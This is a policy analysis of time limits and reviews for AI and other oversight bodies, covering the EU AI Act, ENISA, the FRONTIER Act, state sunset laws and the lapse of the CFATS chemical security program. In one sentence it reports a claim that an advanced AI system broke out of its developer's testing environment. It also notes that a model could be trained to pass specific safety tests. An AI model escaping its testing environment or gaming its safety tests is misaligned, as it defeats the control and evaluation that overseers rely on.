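The European Union has tried three compromises between automatic expiry and a mandate that lasts until repeal. Its AI Act requires officials to review the law on fixed dates, but no oversight body closes if they do it late or badly. The same law renews some powers automatically unless lawmakers object. The EU also kept its cybersecurity agency on temporary mandates for 15 years before making it permanent. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would create a permanent regulator whose emergency orders expire, but the bill had not left committee by September.

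### Reviews that do not threaten the body

Neither the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, nor the AI Office that helps enforce it has an end date. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under Article 112, the Commission must report at set times to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Those two institutions pass EU laws together, usually on a proposal from the Commission.

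*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to review the law on a fixed schedule. Every year, the Commission must assess whether to change the Act's lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2, 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough power and money. By August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix weaknesses in enforcement. It must also assess enforcement by August 2, 2031.

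The Commission's reason for this design is that it lets the rules adapt to new technology while they stay in force. It published its first yearly assessment in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Article 112 sets no consequence for a late report.

European Commission officials consulted member states, companies, academics and the public for the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). They also reviewed 3,791 incidents collected by an international database between January 2024 and May 2025, and examined about 30 percent of them more closely. The one probable gap they found was that the AI Act did not ban AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. On most other points they thought it was too early to judge, and wanted at least a year's experience with the bans first. When the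 report came out, the bans had applied for more than 15 months, but nobody could yet enforce them.

Two months later the EU closed the gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, banned such systems from December 2, 2026, and its preamble mentions the duty to keep the list of bans under review. The report may have had little influence on the ban, because Parliament adopted its position on June 16, less than four weeks after the report, and the law had been under negotiation since the previous November.

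The Omnibus left Article 112 unchanged but made the coming reviews harder. It delayed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The Commission still has to report on how well supervision is working by August 2, 2028. It will have eight months of experience with the first group of rules instead of two years, and the second group will start on the day the report is due.

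Parliament and the Council also strengthened the AI Office two years before the 2028 evaluation meant to show whether it needed strengthening. The Omnibus made the Office the only authority for many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and let its officials inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. The required review did not stop legislators from acting sooner when they saw a reason to, which is an advantage over a fixed trial period. But it also means the evaluation may matter less than its place in the law suggests.

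The Commission will also be evaluating its own department, the AI Office. Article 112 requires it to consider whether the office needs more power, but not whether it has too much or should close. An outside reviewer with a broader question would be more likely to find fault. Even then, Parliament and the Council could ignore the findings, and the office would keep operating.

### Renewal by silence

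Article 97 of the AI Act sets an end date only for the Commission's power to adopt *delegated acts*, which supplement a law or amend its less essential parts without a new vote on the whole law. For example, the Commission can use them to add a use to the high-risk list or to change the amount of computing above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Most of these powers run for five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before the period ends, so by about November 1, 2028. Parliament or the Council then has until about May 1, 2029, to oppose an extension. If neither does, the powers continue for another five years, to August 2034, without a vote.

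This arrangement grew out of a disagreement over the Lisbon Treaty, which requires every law that delegates power to the European Commission to define how long the delegation lasts. In *Implementation of Article 290* (2009), the Commission argued that this requirement did not call for sunset clauses. It said that having to propose a new law whenever a power expired would defeat the purpose of delegation, which was to save time. It wanted delegations to last indefinitely in principle, and noted that legislators could reserve a right to revoke them. If legislators insisted on an end date, the Commission wanted the power to renew automatically after a report unless they stopped it.

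The European Parliament's legal affairs committee replied in its *Report on the power of legislative delegation* (2010) that a delegation "cannot be indefinite", but it accepted tacit renewal if either institution could prevent it. When the Commission later proposed to convert a series of older laws to the new system, Parliament amended the proposal to limit the powers to five years, with tacit extension. Article 97 thus combines the time limit Parliament wanted with the Commission's preference for silent renewal.

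Tacit renewal prevents a useful power from ending because legislators ran out of time, which is the accident that worries defenders of lasting mandates. It also makes a power easier to end than if repeal were required, because one institution can end it alone. That institution has to object openly, whereas under an ordinary sunset clause a committee chair can end a power by not scheduling a vote.

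The five-year limit adds less than it seems to, because Parliament or the Council can already revoke the powers at any time, with effect from the day after publication, and either can block an individual delegated act within three months. The limit does add a report and a deadline for reading it, but the powers continue even if nobody reads it.

Reports of this kind can contain useful facts. The EU's law on spirit drinks has a similar clause with a seven-year period, and in its report, carried by EU Monitor, the Commission disclosed that it had not used three of its delegated powers. A legislator might reasonably ask why the Commission should keep them, but under tacit renewal the Commission doesn't have to answer unless someone objects.

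The 2026 amendments kept this system and added two powers with a separate five-year period. One lets the Commission limit parts of the AI Act for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. The other concerns the designation of the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. These two powers therefore come up for renewal in July 2031, two years after the rest.

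Article 112 requires yearly assessments of the high-risk list and the list of bans only until the delegation period in Article 97 ends, but there are now two such periods, and it is unclear which one counts. The sensible reading is that the older one does, because it covers the power to change the high-risk list. The yearly assessments would then probably stop if Parliament refused to extend that power in 2029. There is no good reason for the review of the list of bans to depend on that renewal, because the Commission has no delegated power over that list, which only a new law can change.

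The wording on reports is also imprecise. Parliament and the Council may object before the end of "each period", but the Commission must report before the end of "the five-year period". Read literally, this might require a report only before the first renewal. The Commission would probably report each time anyway, but a legislature copying the clause should explicitly require a report before every renewal.

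If an objection ended these powers, the damage would be limited. The AI Office would stay open and the Act would remain in force, but the Commission could no longer update the lists and thresholds itself. Closing a testing center would do more harm, so tacit renewal may be more useful there than in the EU law that uses it. However, the United States could not simply copy it. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote, and a clause letting one chamber block a renewal would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason.

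### The EU cybersecurity agency's 15 years on probation

The EU founded ENISA, its network and information security agency, in March 2004 with a five-year mandate. ENISA advised governments and EU institutions and could not compel companies to do anything, so it was similar to today's AI safety institutes. EU legislators extended or replaced its mandate four times.

| Year of the law | New end date | What legislators decided |
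|---|---|---|
| 2004 | March 2009 | To found the agency for five years |
| 2008 | March 2012 | To give it three more years with the same tasks |
| 2011 | September 2013 | To give it 18 more months with the same tasks |
| 2013 | June 2020 | To give it a new seven-year mandate with wider tasks |
| 2019 | None | To make it permanent and give it a role in certifying the security of products |

The founding law required the Commission to evaluate ENISA by March 2007, two years before the mandate expired. The timing was good because evaluators had a record to examine and legislators had time to respond. The outside experts who evaluated the agency concluded that the reasons for having it still held but that its results fell short of its founders' hopes. The agency had too few specialists, an unclear mandate, and an office on Crete, far from the people it was supposed to advise.

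In November 2007 the Commission proposed to close ENISA and give its work to a new telecommunications authority. Parliament and the national governments rejected that plan but had not agreed on what ENISA should become, so in 2008 they extended its mandate to allow more time for discussion. The Commission proposed a new mandate in 2010, and the 2011 extension kept the agency open until the long negotiations finished.

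Two of the four decisions therefore did not settle whether ENISA was effective. The 2007 evaluation was critical and the Commission acted on it, yet ENISA kept the same tasks for another six years. It is hard to say whether a permanent agency would have improved sooner. The end dates did make legislators return to the subject, and in 2013 they substantially revised the mandate.

A second large evaluation, in 2017, was more favorable. It found that ENISA had broadly met its objectives on a very small budget, though it still struggled to recruit and keep experts. A 2016 EU directive had already given the agency ongoing tasks in helping governments respond to cyberattacks. The Commission argued that an agency with open-ended tasks should not have an end date, and the 2019 law made ENISA permanent.

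Legislators made ENISA permanent when they found that they had come to rely on it. Its founders had not specified in 2004 what it would have to achieve to become permanent. An AI institute could become permanent in the same way. If a law set up an institute for a five-year trial period, it would help to state at the start what evidence would justify making it permanent, such as tests that found dangers the developers had missed.

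Since 2019 ENISA has been subject to forced review instead. The Commission must evaluate it every five years and may propose changing the law if it thinks the agency's continued operation is no longer justified. Article 112 of the AI Act does not require the Commission to consider whether the AI Office's continued operation is justified.

### A permanent regulator whose orders expire

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act puts the time limit on the regulator's strongest measure, an order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did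 so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, said the rules had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. An order that takes effect immediately but expires quickly addresses both concerns.

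Suppose an auditor finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The auditor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who judges there is no time to hear the developer first and serves a provisional order on day 0. The table shows the case up to a second renewal, assuming each renewal starts when the previous period ends.

| Day | What happens | When the suspension ends if nobody acts |
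|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order | Day 45 |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing, on the last day allowed | Day 45 |
| 40 | The Secretary rules against the developer, on the last day allowed | Day 45 |
| 44 | The Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order | Day 134 |
| 130 | The Secretary makes a new finding and renews the order | Day 224 |
| 220 | The Secretary makes another finding and renews it again | Day 314 |

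The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Lori Trahan gives the duration of a provisional order as 45 days, but the order can end sooner. Under the full text from the US House of Representatives, it also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the developer's application. If the developer applied on day 1 and the Secretary ruled on day 31, the Secretary would have to issue a final order by day 38.

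Under these limits, a missed deadline in the Commerce Department could put a dangerous model back on the market. A final order would require a provisional order that is still in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, a ruling. If the Secretary had not ruled by day 45, the suspension would end, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order without materially different facts. The president and other agencies could not step in either, because section 8 would be the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

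The same exclusivity would have mattered in June 2026, when the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. If officials were acting on the ground of imminent catastrophe, they would have had to follow section 8, which requires written reasons and sets time limits. This partly answers the Cato Institute's complaint about ad hoc orders.

Developers have grounds for complaint too. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds, so if no final order followed, a court might never hear other challenges. The bill also doesn't limit the number of renewals. By day 314 the developer's rivals might well have released better models, and a suspension of that length could harm it nearly as much as a permanent ban.

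The Secretary makes every finding, including the new ones that renewals require. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, the bill's technical regulator, but may overrule that advice. A busy Secretary could sign a new finding that only changed the date on the last one. To guard against this, the bill requires each renewal to be based on current facts, published with limited redactions and reported to Congress within three days. The developer could also ask a federal court to set aside a renewal as arbitrary. Even a weak renewal process gives the developer some protection, because an order without an end date would put the whole burden of getting it lifted on the developer.

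### Ending an order when the risk has passed

A final order can also end before its 90 days are up. Suppose the developer retrains the model on day 240 so that it no longer helps with weapons, and applies to have the order lifted. The Secretary has 14 days to decide. If the model now meets the criteria stated in the order, or lifting the order would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary must rescind it. The model could return on day 254, 60 days before the order would have expired.

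This resembles the kind of functus officio in which power ends because a task is done, but under section 8 the order stays in force until it lapses or the Secretary rescinds it, even if the danger has already gone. The developer could not decide for itself that the retrained model was safe and release it on day 241. This is a sensible precaution, since a mistaken developer could cause the disaster the order was meant to prevent, but it also means someone has to certify that the order's purpose has been accomplished.

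Under the bill that person is again the Secretary, who has reason to be slow. If a released model contributes to deaths, the public will blame the official who allowed its release, while a delay hurts the developer and its customers. The developer can apply again after a refusal, but the Secretary may dismiss a second application that presents no substantial new facts.

Other certifiers would have different faults. The auditor who reported the danger would know the model well, but the developer hires the auditor. A court would be more independent but would depend on the two sides' experts. The government's testing center might be the best choice to answer the technical question, as long as the Secretary could not replace its director for giving an unwelcome answer.

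The choice matters less if the condition is precise. Section 8 requires every order to state the criteria for ending it and to describe a fix where one is possible. A criterion such as "the model no longer poses an unacceptable danger" would leave almost everything to the certifier's judgment. It would be better to require that the model fail to give working instructions in a specified set of tests, run by people who had no part in retraining it. The developer could still train the model to pass those particular tests, so the testers should keep some of the questions secret.

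The EU recently considered a condition of this kind for the start of its rules on high-risk AI. The Commission proposed that the rules for listed uses begin six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. Companies would not have known the start date until the Commission decided. The final law dropped the condition and set the start date at December 2, 2027.

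A condition is harder to use for closing a whole agency. If a law closed an AI testing center once private auditors could do all its work, neither the center's staff nor the developers would be impartial judges of whether the auditors were ready. Congress could ask an independent body to decide, such as the Government Accountability Office. The FRONTIER Act would already require that office to report every year on whether there were enough licensed auditors and whether they were independent. If the office found the auditors ready, starting a wind-down period would be safer than closing the center the same day, in case the auditors proved less capable than expected.

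## Whether an end date leads to a real review

American states have renewed and closed agencies under sunset laws for fifty years, and their experience is the best evidence on whether an end date makes legislators examine an agency or just vote to keep it. The date usually gets the agency onto the legislature's agenda, but a real review depends mostly on whether the legislature has paid for reviewers and given them enough time.

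### Colorado's law and its imitators

The Colorado chapter of Common Cause refined and popularized the sunset idea after frustrated attempts at reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Colorado passed the first sunset law, *Concerning Regulatory Agencies, and Establishing a System for the Periodic Review*, in 1976. Three more states followed that year and 19 in 1977. By the end of 1981, 36 states had sunset laws, according to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States*.

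Twelve states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by about 1990. In a 2001 survey answered by 45 states, 32 had used a sunset process at some point but only 16 still did, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Counts vary because it is not always clear what counts as a sunset law. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* lists ten states, including New York and Virginia, that have no general sunset law but put end dates on selected programs.

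Some states ended their sunset programs because of the cost. South Carolina did so in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in. In 1981, North Carolina's sunset commission was due to review the boards that oversee lawyers and doctors, and both professions disliked its recommendations and opposed the sunset law. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports that the legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination, though it still required its own committees to review certain boards.

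Colorado considered repeal in the same year, but legislators voted two to one to keep the law. They lengthened the review cycle from six years to ten and replaced the state auditor's long audits with reviews by another department. *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981* (March, 1982) describes the first five years as a period of trial and error and says the process eventually became cost-effective. The state still uses the process, which the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services explains to legislators in *The Sunset Process* (2026).

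### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. A Sunset Advisory Commission of ten legislators and two members of the public examines an agency before legislators vote on whether to renew it. A renewal typically lasts twelve years.

The agency first writes a self-evaluation of its work, its performance and the problems it sees. The commission has about 30 staff, who spend three to eight months on each agency. They interview officials and policymakers, ask the public and interest groups for comments, and look at how other states do the same job. They first ask whether the state still needs the agency. Then they publish a report, and the commission holds a public hearing. About a month later it votes on each recommendation, including whether the agency should continue, as the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* explains. Lawyers turn the decisions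 into a bill, which both chambers can amend or reject.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) counts 603 agencies and programs reviewed since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 of them and consolidated 54. The other 507, or 84 percent, continued in some form. The 603 almost certainly includes repeat reviews, because only 134 bodies are scheduled for review over the next twelve years. It also includes some bodies that the legislature cannot abolish through sunset review, such as river authorities, so these figures understate the closure rate among agencies that could be closed.

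The commission also estimates, largely from projections, that its reviews have produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar of its own funding. For the 2025 session, it forecast net savings of $135 million over five years, with a small net cost in the first two years. One item, getting prisoners into rehabilitation programs sooner, accounts for $147 million, which is more than the net figure. The commission added the forecast to its running total before any of the savings had occurred.

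In that session, an end date also helped legislators replace the people in charge of the state lottery without stopping the lottery itself. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025), three of the 12 bodies under review were subject to abolition: the prison department, the information technology department and the lottery commission. Legislators renewed the first two. They let the lottery commission close after reviewers found that it had often been passive in critical functions, and they moved the lottery to the state's licensing department with a new end date in 2029.

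But reviews led to new laws even for bodies that the legislature could not abolish. Five of the eight bills that came out of the 2025 reviews were for such bodies, and four of those five passed. The fifth, for the Texas Ethics Commission, failed, and that commission will have another review in 12 years. This is a tiny sample, and the four successful bills, all for river authorities, had no effect on the state budget. Still, the result gives some support to the European approach of requiring a review without threatening to close the body.

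Requiring legislators to pass a bill to keep an agency open also has drawbacks. In 2009 the bill for the Texas transportation department failed, and legislators held a short special session to keep the department open, according to the Texas Comptroller. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a group that wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used the process to increase the size and scope of government. It proposes removing the "must pass" rule so the commission can concentrate on cuts.

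### What the people who ran the reviews reported

In April 1981 Common Cause surveyed the officials responsible for sunset reviews in 35 states, and all 35 replied. Stephens reported that the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976. They had closed almost one in five, modified one in three and renewed fewer than half with little or no change.

Some of the closures only removed defunct agencies from the statute book. Mississippi found that just one of the 16 agencies it scheduled for review in 1980 was functioning. But a third of the states also saw agencies improve their operations before the reviews began, which a count of closures would not show.

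The effort put into reviews varied enormously. The median review took 500 hours, about three months of one person's work. Tennessee spent 6,000 hours reviewing its mental health department and fewer than 50 on four agriculture boards combined. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, less than a minute for each, and it did much the same a year later. Alabama's law set an end date for each agency, but nobody could have reviewed them all properly in that time.

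Legislators often heard only from members of the licensed professions. A third of the respondents said that no one else had contacted them about the reviews. In 70 percent of the states, the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer. Common Cause also compared campaign contributions in Texas with the share of the commission's recommendations that became law in 1979. Legislators adopted the fewest recommendations for the two professions that had given the most, lawyers and real estate agents.

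Two-thirds of the respondents said agencies had become more efficient and accountable. This is weak evidence, because many were judging their own work, and Common Cause had campaigned for sunset laws since 1976. Their complaints are more believable. Half said the reviews took too long, and almost half said they lacked good measures of agency performance.

Kearney's *Sunset* (1990) reports a second survey, from 1988 and 1989, of the states that had adopted sunset laws. Kearney thought the changes to agencies' work and procedures were more important than the closures. According to Daniels, the states had closed 271 agencies in the first six years and a total of 325 by January 1989, so only about 54 closed after that first period. The boards that nobody would defend may have been closed in the early reviews, and several states had stopped reviewing. Some of the drop may also come from differences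 in how the two surveys counted closures.

Closing agencies did not necessarily make government smaller. Florida closed 90 agencies after 1978 and created 104 new ones. Kearney also found that, apart from Illinois, the states that dropped their sunset laws had weak legislatures, whose part-time members had too few staff for the work. Illinois had closed 50 agencies before it dropped its law.

Neither survey shows how many agencies the same states would have closed without a sunset law. That is a serious gap, because Lewis's study of federal agencies showed that agencies also close without such laws.

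### Did the laws change spending or growth?

Statistical studies can compare states that adopted sunset laws with states that did not, but the two groups already differed before adoption. Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson found in 1981 that adopters tended to have less professional legislatures, less party conflict and larger bureaucracies. *Get in line*, a later article, also links sunset laws to a form of part-time legislature. If states with less professional legislatures tend to pass these laws, a later difference in spending might come from the legislature rather than the law.

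Daniels checked 48 states against three rankings of how quickly each state takes up new policies. On two of the three, states that were usually slow had adopted sunset laws early. The article also reports that adopters as a group were quicker than other states to take up new policies, but its figures appear to be in the wrong columns. The ranks of 48 states must average 24.5, and the published averages for the 34 adopters and 14 non-adopters fit that only if they are swapped. With the averages swapped, the two results agree. Adopters were generally slow to take up new policies, while quicker states such as California, Massachusetts and New York had no general sunset law.

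Waller, in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, used data on spending and employment to study the sunset laws of 30 states, and found that states with sunset programs reduced state-level spending while providing more services. The main difficulty in crediting the laws for this is that voters who want a leaner government may elect legislators who both pass a sunset law and cut budgets. Lower state spending might also mean that cities and counties are paying for more.

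*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove, 2016) compared the review rules of all 50 states and found that sunset provisions did the most to reduce the amount of regulation. The same selection problem applies, and having fewer rules doesn't show that legislators removed the right ones.

Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones found the most dramatic result. They compared income changes from 1963 to 2022 in states that adopted sunset laws with those in other states. They also compared adopting states with artificial ones built from weighted mixtures of real states, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that adoption was associated, on average, with a rise of about 27 percent, or $9,000, in economic output per person within ten years.

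The estimated average effect is too large to be believable as the result of reviewing state boards. Several early adopters, including Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas, produced oil, and its price rose steeply soon after they passed their laws. The average effect became meaningfully smaller when Quandt and Jones left out states without a good match, and some groups of adopters showed smaller or even negative effects. Quandt and Jones conclude only that sunset laws can help if states design and enforce them credibly.

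Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, explain sunset laws as a bargaining tool. Governors and interest groups also try to influence state agencies, and an end date makes the legislature's threat to close an agency credible, so the agency gives more weight to what legislators want. If this is right, an agency may change its behavior without any serious review. Studies of spending or regulation cannot distinguish this pressure from careful oversight, but the difference matters a great deal for a body that is supposed to report test results honestly.

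### What Congress does with expiry dates

Congress often keeps funding programs past the end dates in their authorizations. In fiscal year 2025 it funded programs under 1,326 expired authorizations of appropriations, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The office linked $500 billion of spending to 457 of them but could not determine the amounts for the other 869, so the true total was higher, as RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) notes. The previous year's figures were $516 billion and 491 authorizations, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie Programs and a 500 Billion Oversight Failure*.

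Congress appears to ignore these funding dates, and legislators lose almost nothing by missing one. The count is therefore weak evidence of how Congress would treat an end date that closed an agency. It is still a useful warning about the House Science Committee's CAISI bill, because the bill's only time limit is a funding date. Judging by this record, Congress could easily keep funding the center after 2032 without looking closely at its work.

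Under a 1972 law, each federal advisory committee ends after two years unless a statute gives it a different term or someone renews it for another two. If an agency set up the committee itself, the head of the agency can usually renew it without a vote in Congress. Renewal can therefore become routine, because the official who wanted the committee's advice signs the new charter and nobody has to show that the advice was good. The two-year limit does remove committees that everyone has forgotten. An administration that dislikes a committee doesn't have to wait for the limit, as the mass dismissals at the Department of Homeland Security showed.

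### Reviewing a small AI testing center

A sunset review of an AI testing center would need people who could judge its tests. State reviewers have mostly been policy analysts, accountants and lawyers. Reviewers with those backgrounds could check whether the center met its deadlines and spent its money properly, but not whether it had a sound method for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons. Almost a quarter of the states in the 1981 survey hired outside contractors, and Congress could do the same.

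Many of the people who know enough to review an AI oversight body work for AI developers or hope to. Texas bars anyone from serving as a public member of its sunset commission if they or their spouse work for a business that an agency under review regulates, or own more than 10 percent of one. A similar rule for AI would exclude some of the best-qualified reviewers, but without one, developers' employees could be judging the center that tests their companies' models.

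Reviewers would also need to see confidential results, and Texas offers a good example. Its commission can issue subpoenas, attend closed meetings and read privileged files. An agency doesn't give up its legal privileges by opening those files, and it can require reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements. Anyone who knowingly misuses the information commits a crime. The commission considers an agency's cybersecurity but may not discuss it at public hearings. The same rule would suit a test that shows how to get around an AI model's safeguards, though the public would then have to trust the reviewers on the most important part of the center's work.

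State reviewers can't see everything, because agencies may black out material that federal law forbids them to disclose. Reviewers of a federal center would probably need security clearances, and getting them could use up months of the review.

The three-year mandate in the June draft would leave very little time. The table applies the Texas schedule to the center, again on the assumption that the draft became law on December 7, 2026.

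| Stage | Texas agency ending in 2027 | AI center ending in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation due | September 1, 2025 | December 7, 2027 |
| Staff review, hearing and commission vote | September 2025 to January 2027 | December 2027 to April 2029 |
| Legislature considers the bill | January to June 2027 | April to September 2029 |
| End date | September 1, 2027 | December 7, 2029 |

The center would have to finish its self-evaluation on the day large developers were due to hire their first licensed auditors, so it would have no audits to write about. Congress could shorten the process by having the staff review only this one body. If the review took eight months, the vote followed a month later and Congress then had six months to act, work could start in September 2028. By then two rounds of audits might be complete. That would be enough to spot obvious failures but probably not to tell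 whether the center had made models safer.

Reviewers would also have to seek views from outside the industry. Developers would follow every stage because the result would affect their products, much as doctors and lawyers followed the state reviews. Most of the people the tests protect would not know a hearing was taking place. Texas takes confidential comments before its staff report comes out, which could help a developer's employee who believed the company had misled the center.

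Such a review might not address one of the center's biggest problems, a shortage of money or staff. The Texas process does not consider agencies' requests for more of either, which go through the budget. A similar review could find that the center had tested too few models but not consider its request for a larger budget.

Texas has given another technical security body, the Texas Cyber Command, more time before its first sunset review. The legislature created it in 2025 to take over the state's cybersecurity work, and the review is due in 2031.

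## What happened when oversight powers lapsed

Most state reviews ended in renewal, so they show little about what happens when a power ends. Three US federal laws that expired show more. Congress let a security program for chemical plants lapse in 2023 and legal protections for sharing information about cyberattacks lapse in 2025, although both had broad bipartisan support. The law on independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials, expired in 1999 after months of hearings. Congress let it lapse because prominent people on both sides had concluded that it worked badly.

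### The chemical security program

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program (CFATS) in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. By 2023 the department's cyber-defense agency, which ran the program, had classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. These facilities had to write security plans that met 18 standards, accept inspections and have people with access to restricted areas vetted for terrorist ties, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

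Congress had already extended the program four times when it came up for renewal again in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. On July 26, Gary Peters of Michigan, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee, asked the Senate to pass the House bill quickly by unanimous consent. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, and under that procedure a single senator's objection blocks passage.

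Paul complained that the committee had held no hearings on whether the program worked. He argued that insurers and self-interest would make companies protect their plants anyway, and that big companies like regulation because it keeps out smaller competitors. But the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) shows that he also offered to let the program continue if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have had every new bill checked for overlap with existing programs. Peters objected to letting the program expire over what he called "a completely unrelated bill". The Senate left for its recess, and the program's authority ended on July 28.

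Paul was right about the hearings. The end date had put the program on the Senate's agenda without producing a review, much as in the weaker state sunset programs. In 2021 GAO had compared CFATS with eight other federal chemical security programs and found that six had some requirements that duplicated those of CFATS for certain facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) points out that the same study also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some facilities from CFATS. A committee could have used these findings to improve the program. Paul offered to let it continue unchanged in return for a different bill, so it is hard to see the lapse as a verdict on CFATS.

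### What stopped and what continued

Facilities' legal duties to report their chemicals and follow their security plans ended immediately, and the agency closed the online portal where they had submitted names for vetting. A union official said in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* that the agency canceled upcoming inspections and told its inspectors they could not process reports or deal with emails about the program.

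The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs and moved to ChemLock, a voluntary program that offers companies free security assessments, exercises and advice. Plants could keep their fences and cameras, but nobody could require them to pay someone to monitor the cameras. Plants could still run credit checks on new employees, but they could not check anyone against the terrorist watchlist because only the government has access to it.

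Four months later, the agency published estimates of the lapse's effects. Before the lapse, it had inspected about 160 sites a month and found security gaps in more than a third of inspections. It had also vetted about 9,000 names a month, so facilities had presumably given or refused access to some 36,000 people without knowing whether they were on the list. *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) reported that at least 200 more facilities had probably acquired dangerous chemicals. After six months, the estimates had grown to more than 900 missed inspections and 54,000 unvetted people, according to Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals*.

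The agency appears to have estimated these figures by multiplying its earlier monthly rates by the number of months in the lapse, and it was urging Congress to renew the program at the time. They are probably a fair guide to how many checks did not happen, but they do not measure thefts or attacks.

Murray, who ran the agency's chemical security work, also wrote that it "likely would have identified" a known or suspected terrorist during those four months. The department has since reported that the whole program found 13 matches among about 500,000 people. At that rate, vetting 36,000 people would have had about a 61 percent chance of finding at least one match. The program found its 13 matches over a little more than seven and a half years, which works out to a 43 percent chance of at least one in any four months. Given both estimates, "likely" was a slight stretch. By late November 2026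 the gap had lasted 40 months, long enough to miss about six to nine matches at the same rates. A match shows only that someone was on the list, but the vetting was cheap, at about $500,000 a year.

### Three years without CFATS

The effects became harder to measure as time passed. By June 2026 the agency had still not formally assessed how ending the program had affected security. GAO tried to analyze old inspection and violation records, but found that the agency no longer maintained them well enough for the data to be reliable. Much of the best evidence would therefore be unusable if Congress wanted to decide now whether CFATS had been worth its cost.

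GAO had to rely mainly on interviews. Agency officials, an industry council, three trade associations and six companies all said the most serious problem was losing the ability to vet staff for terrorist ties. All six companies had belonged to the program, and GAO warns that their views may not represent the whole industry. Still, companies usually ask the government to screen their staff only when they see a benefit.

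In September 2024, 14 months after the lapse, the agency still had 214 people working on chemical security, or 96 percent of its authorized positions, despite some people's fears that it would quickly lose its experts. A year later it had 52. GAO attributes that drop to the staff reductions of 2025, which affected much of the government. The lapse may have made the chemical specialists easier to cut, since the agency no longer had inspections it was legally required to carry out, but that is only a guess.

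After the cuts, several companies said they no longer knew whom to call with a security question. One recalled that its contact at the agency had brought in the police, the fire department, a hazardous materials team, social services and the railroad that owned the land next door when an illegal campfire spread to the company's perimeter fence. Companies had also been willing to discuss their weaknesses frankly with officials they had known for years.

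CFATS had not returned by September 2026. Representative Laurel Lee of Florida had tried to revive it through an amendment to a defense authorization bill, according to 3E, a company that tracks chemical regulation. Chemical distributors also lobbied for it at their annual meeting in Washington, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Advocates Converge on Capitol Hill for Security, Tax Reform*. It is unusual for an industry to spend years trying to bring back its regulator, though Paul's point about large companies and their smaller competitors might explain some of the support.

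Even staff vetting, the most popular part of the program, has proved difficult to restore without a new law. In September 2026, GAO recommended that the agency take the smaller step of finding a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for the power if necessary. The department refused, citing privacy, legal and resource problems. Agency officials had told GAO that they had no explicit authority to restore the old vetting and had never formally assessed whether they could run a voluntary version. They also worried that far more than 3,200 facilities might sign up.

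### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. It shields them from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and keeps what they give the government out of public-records releases. The law did not create a regulator, and Congress set it to expire after ten years.

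| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
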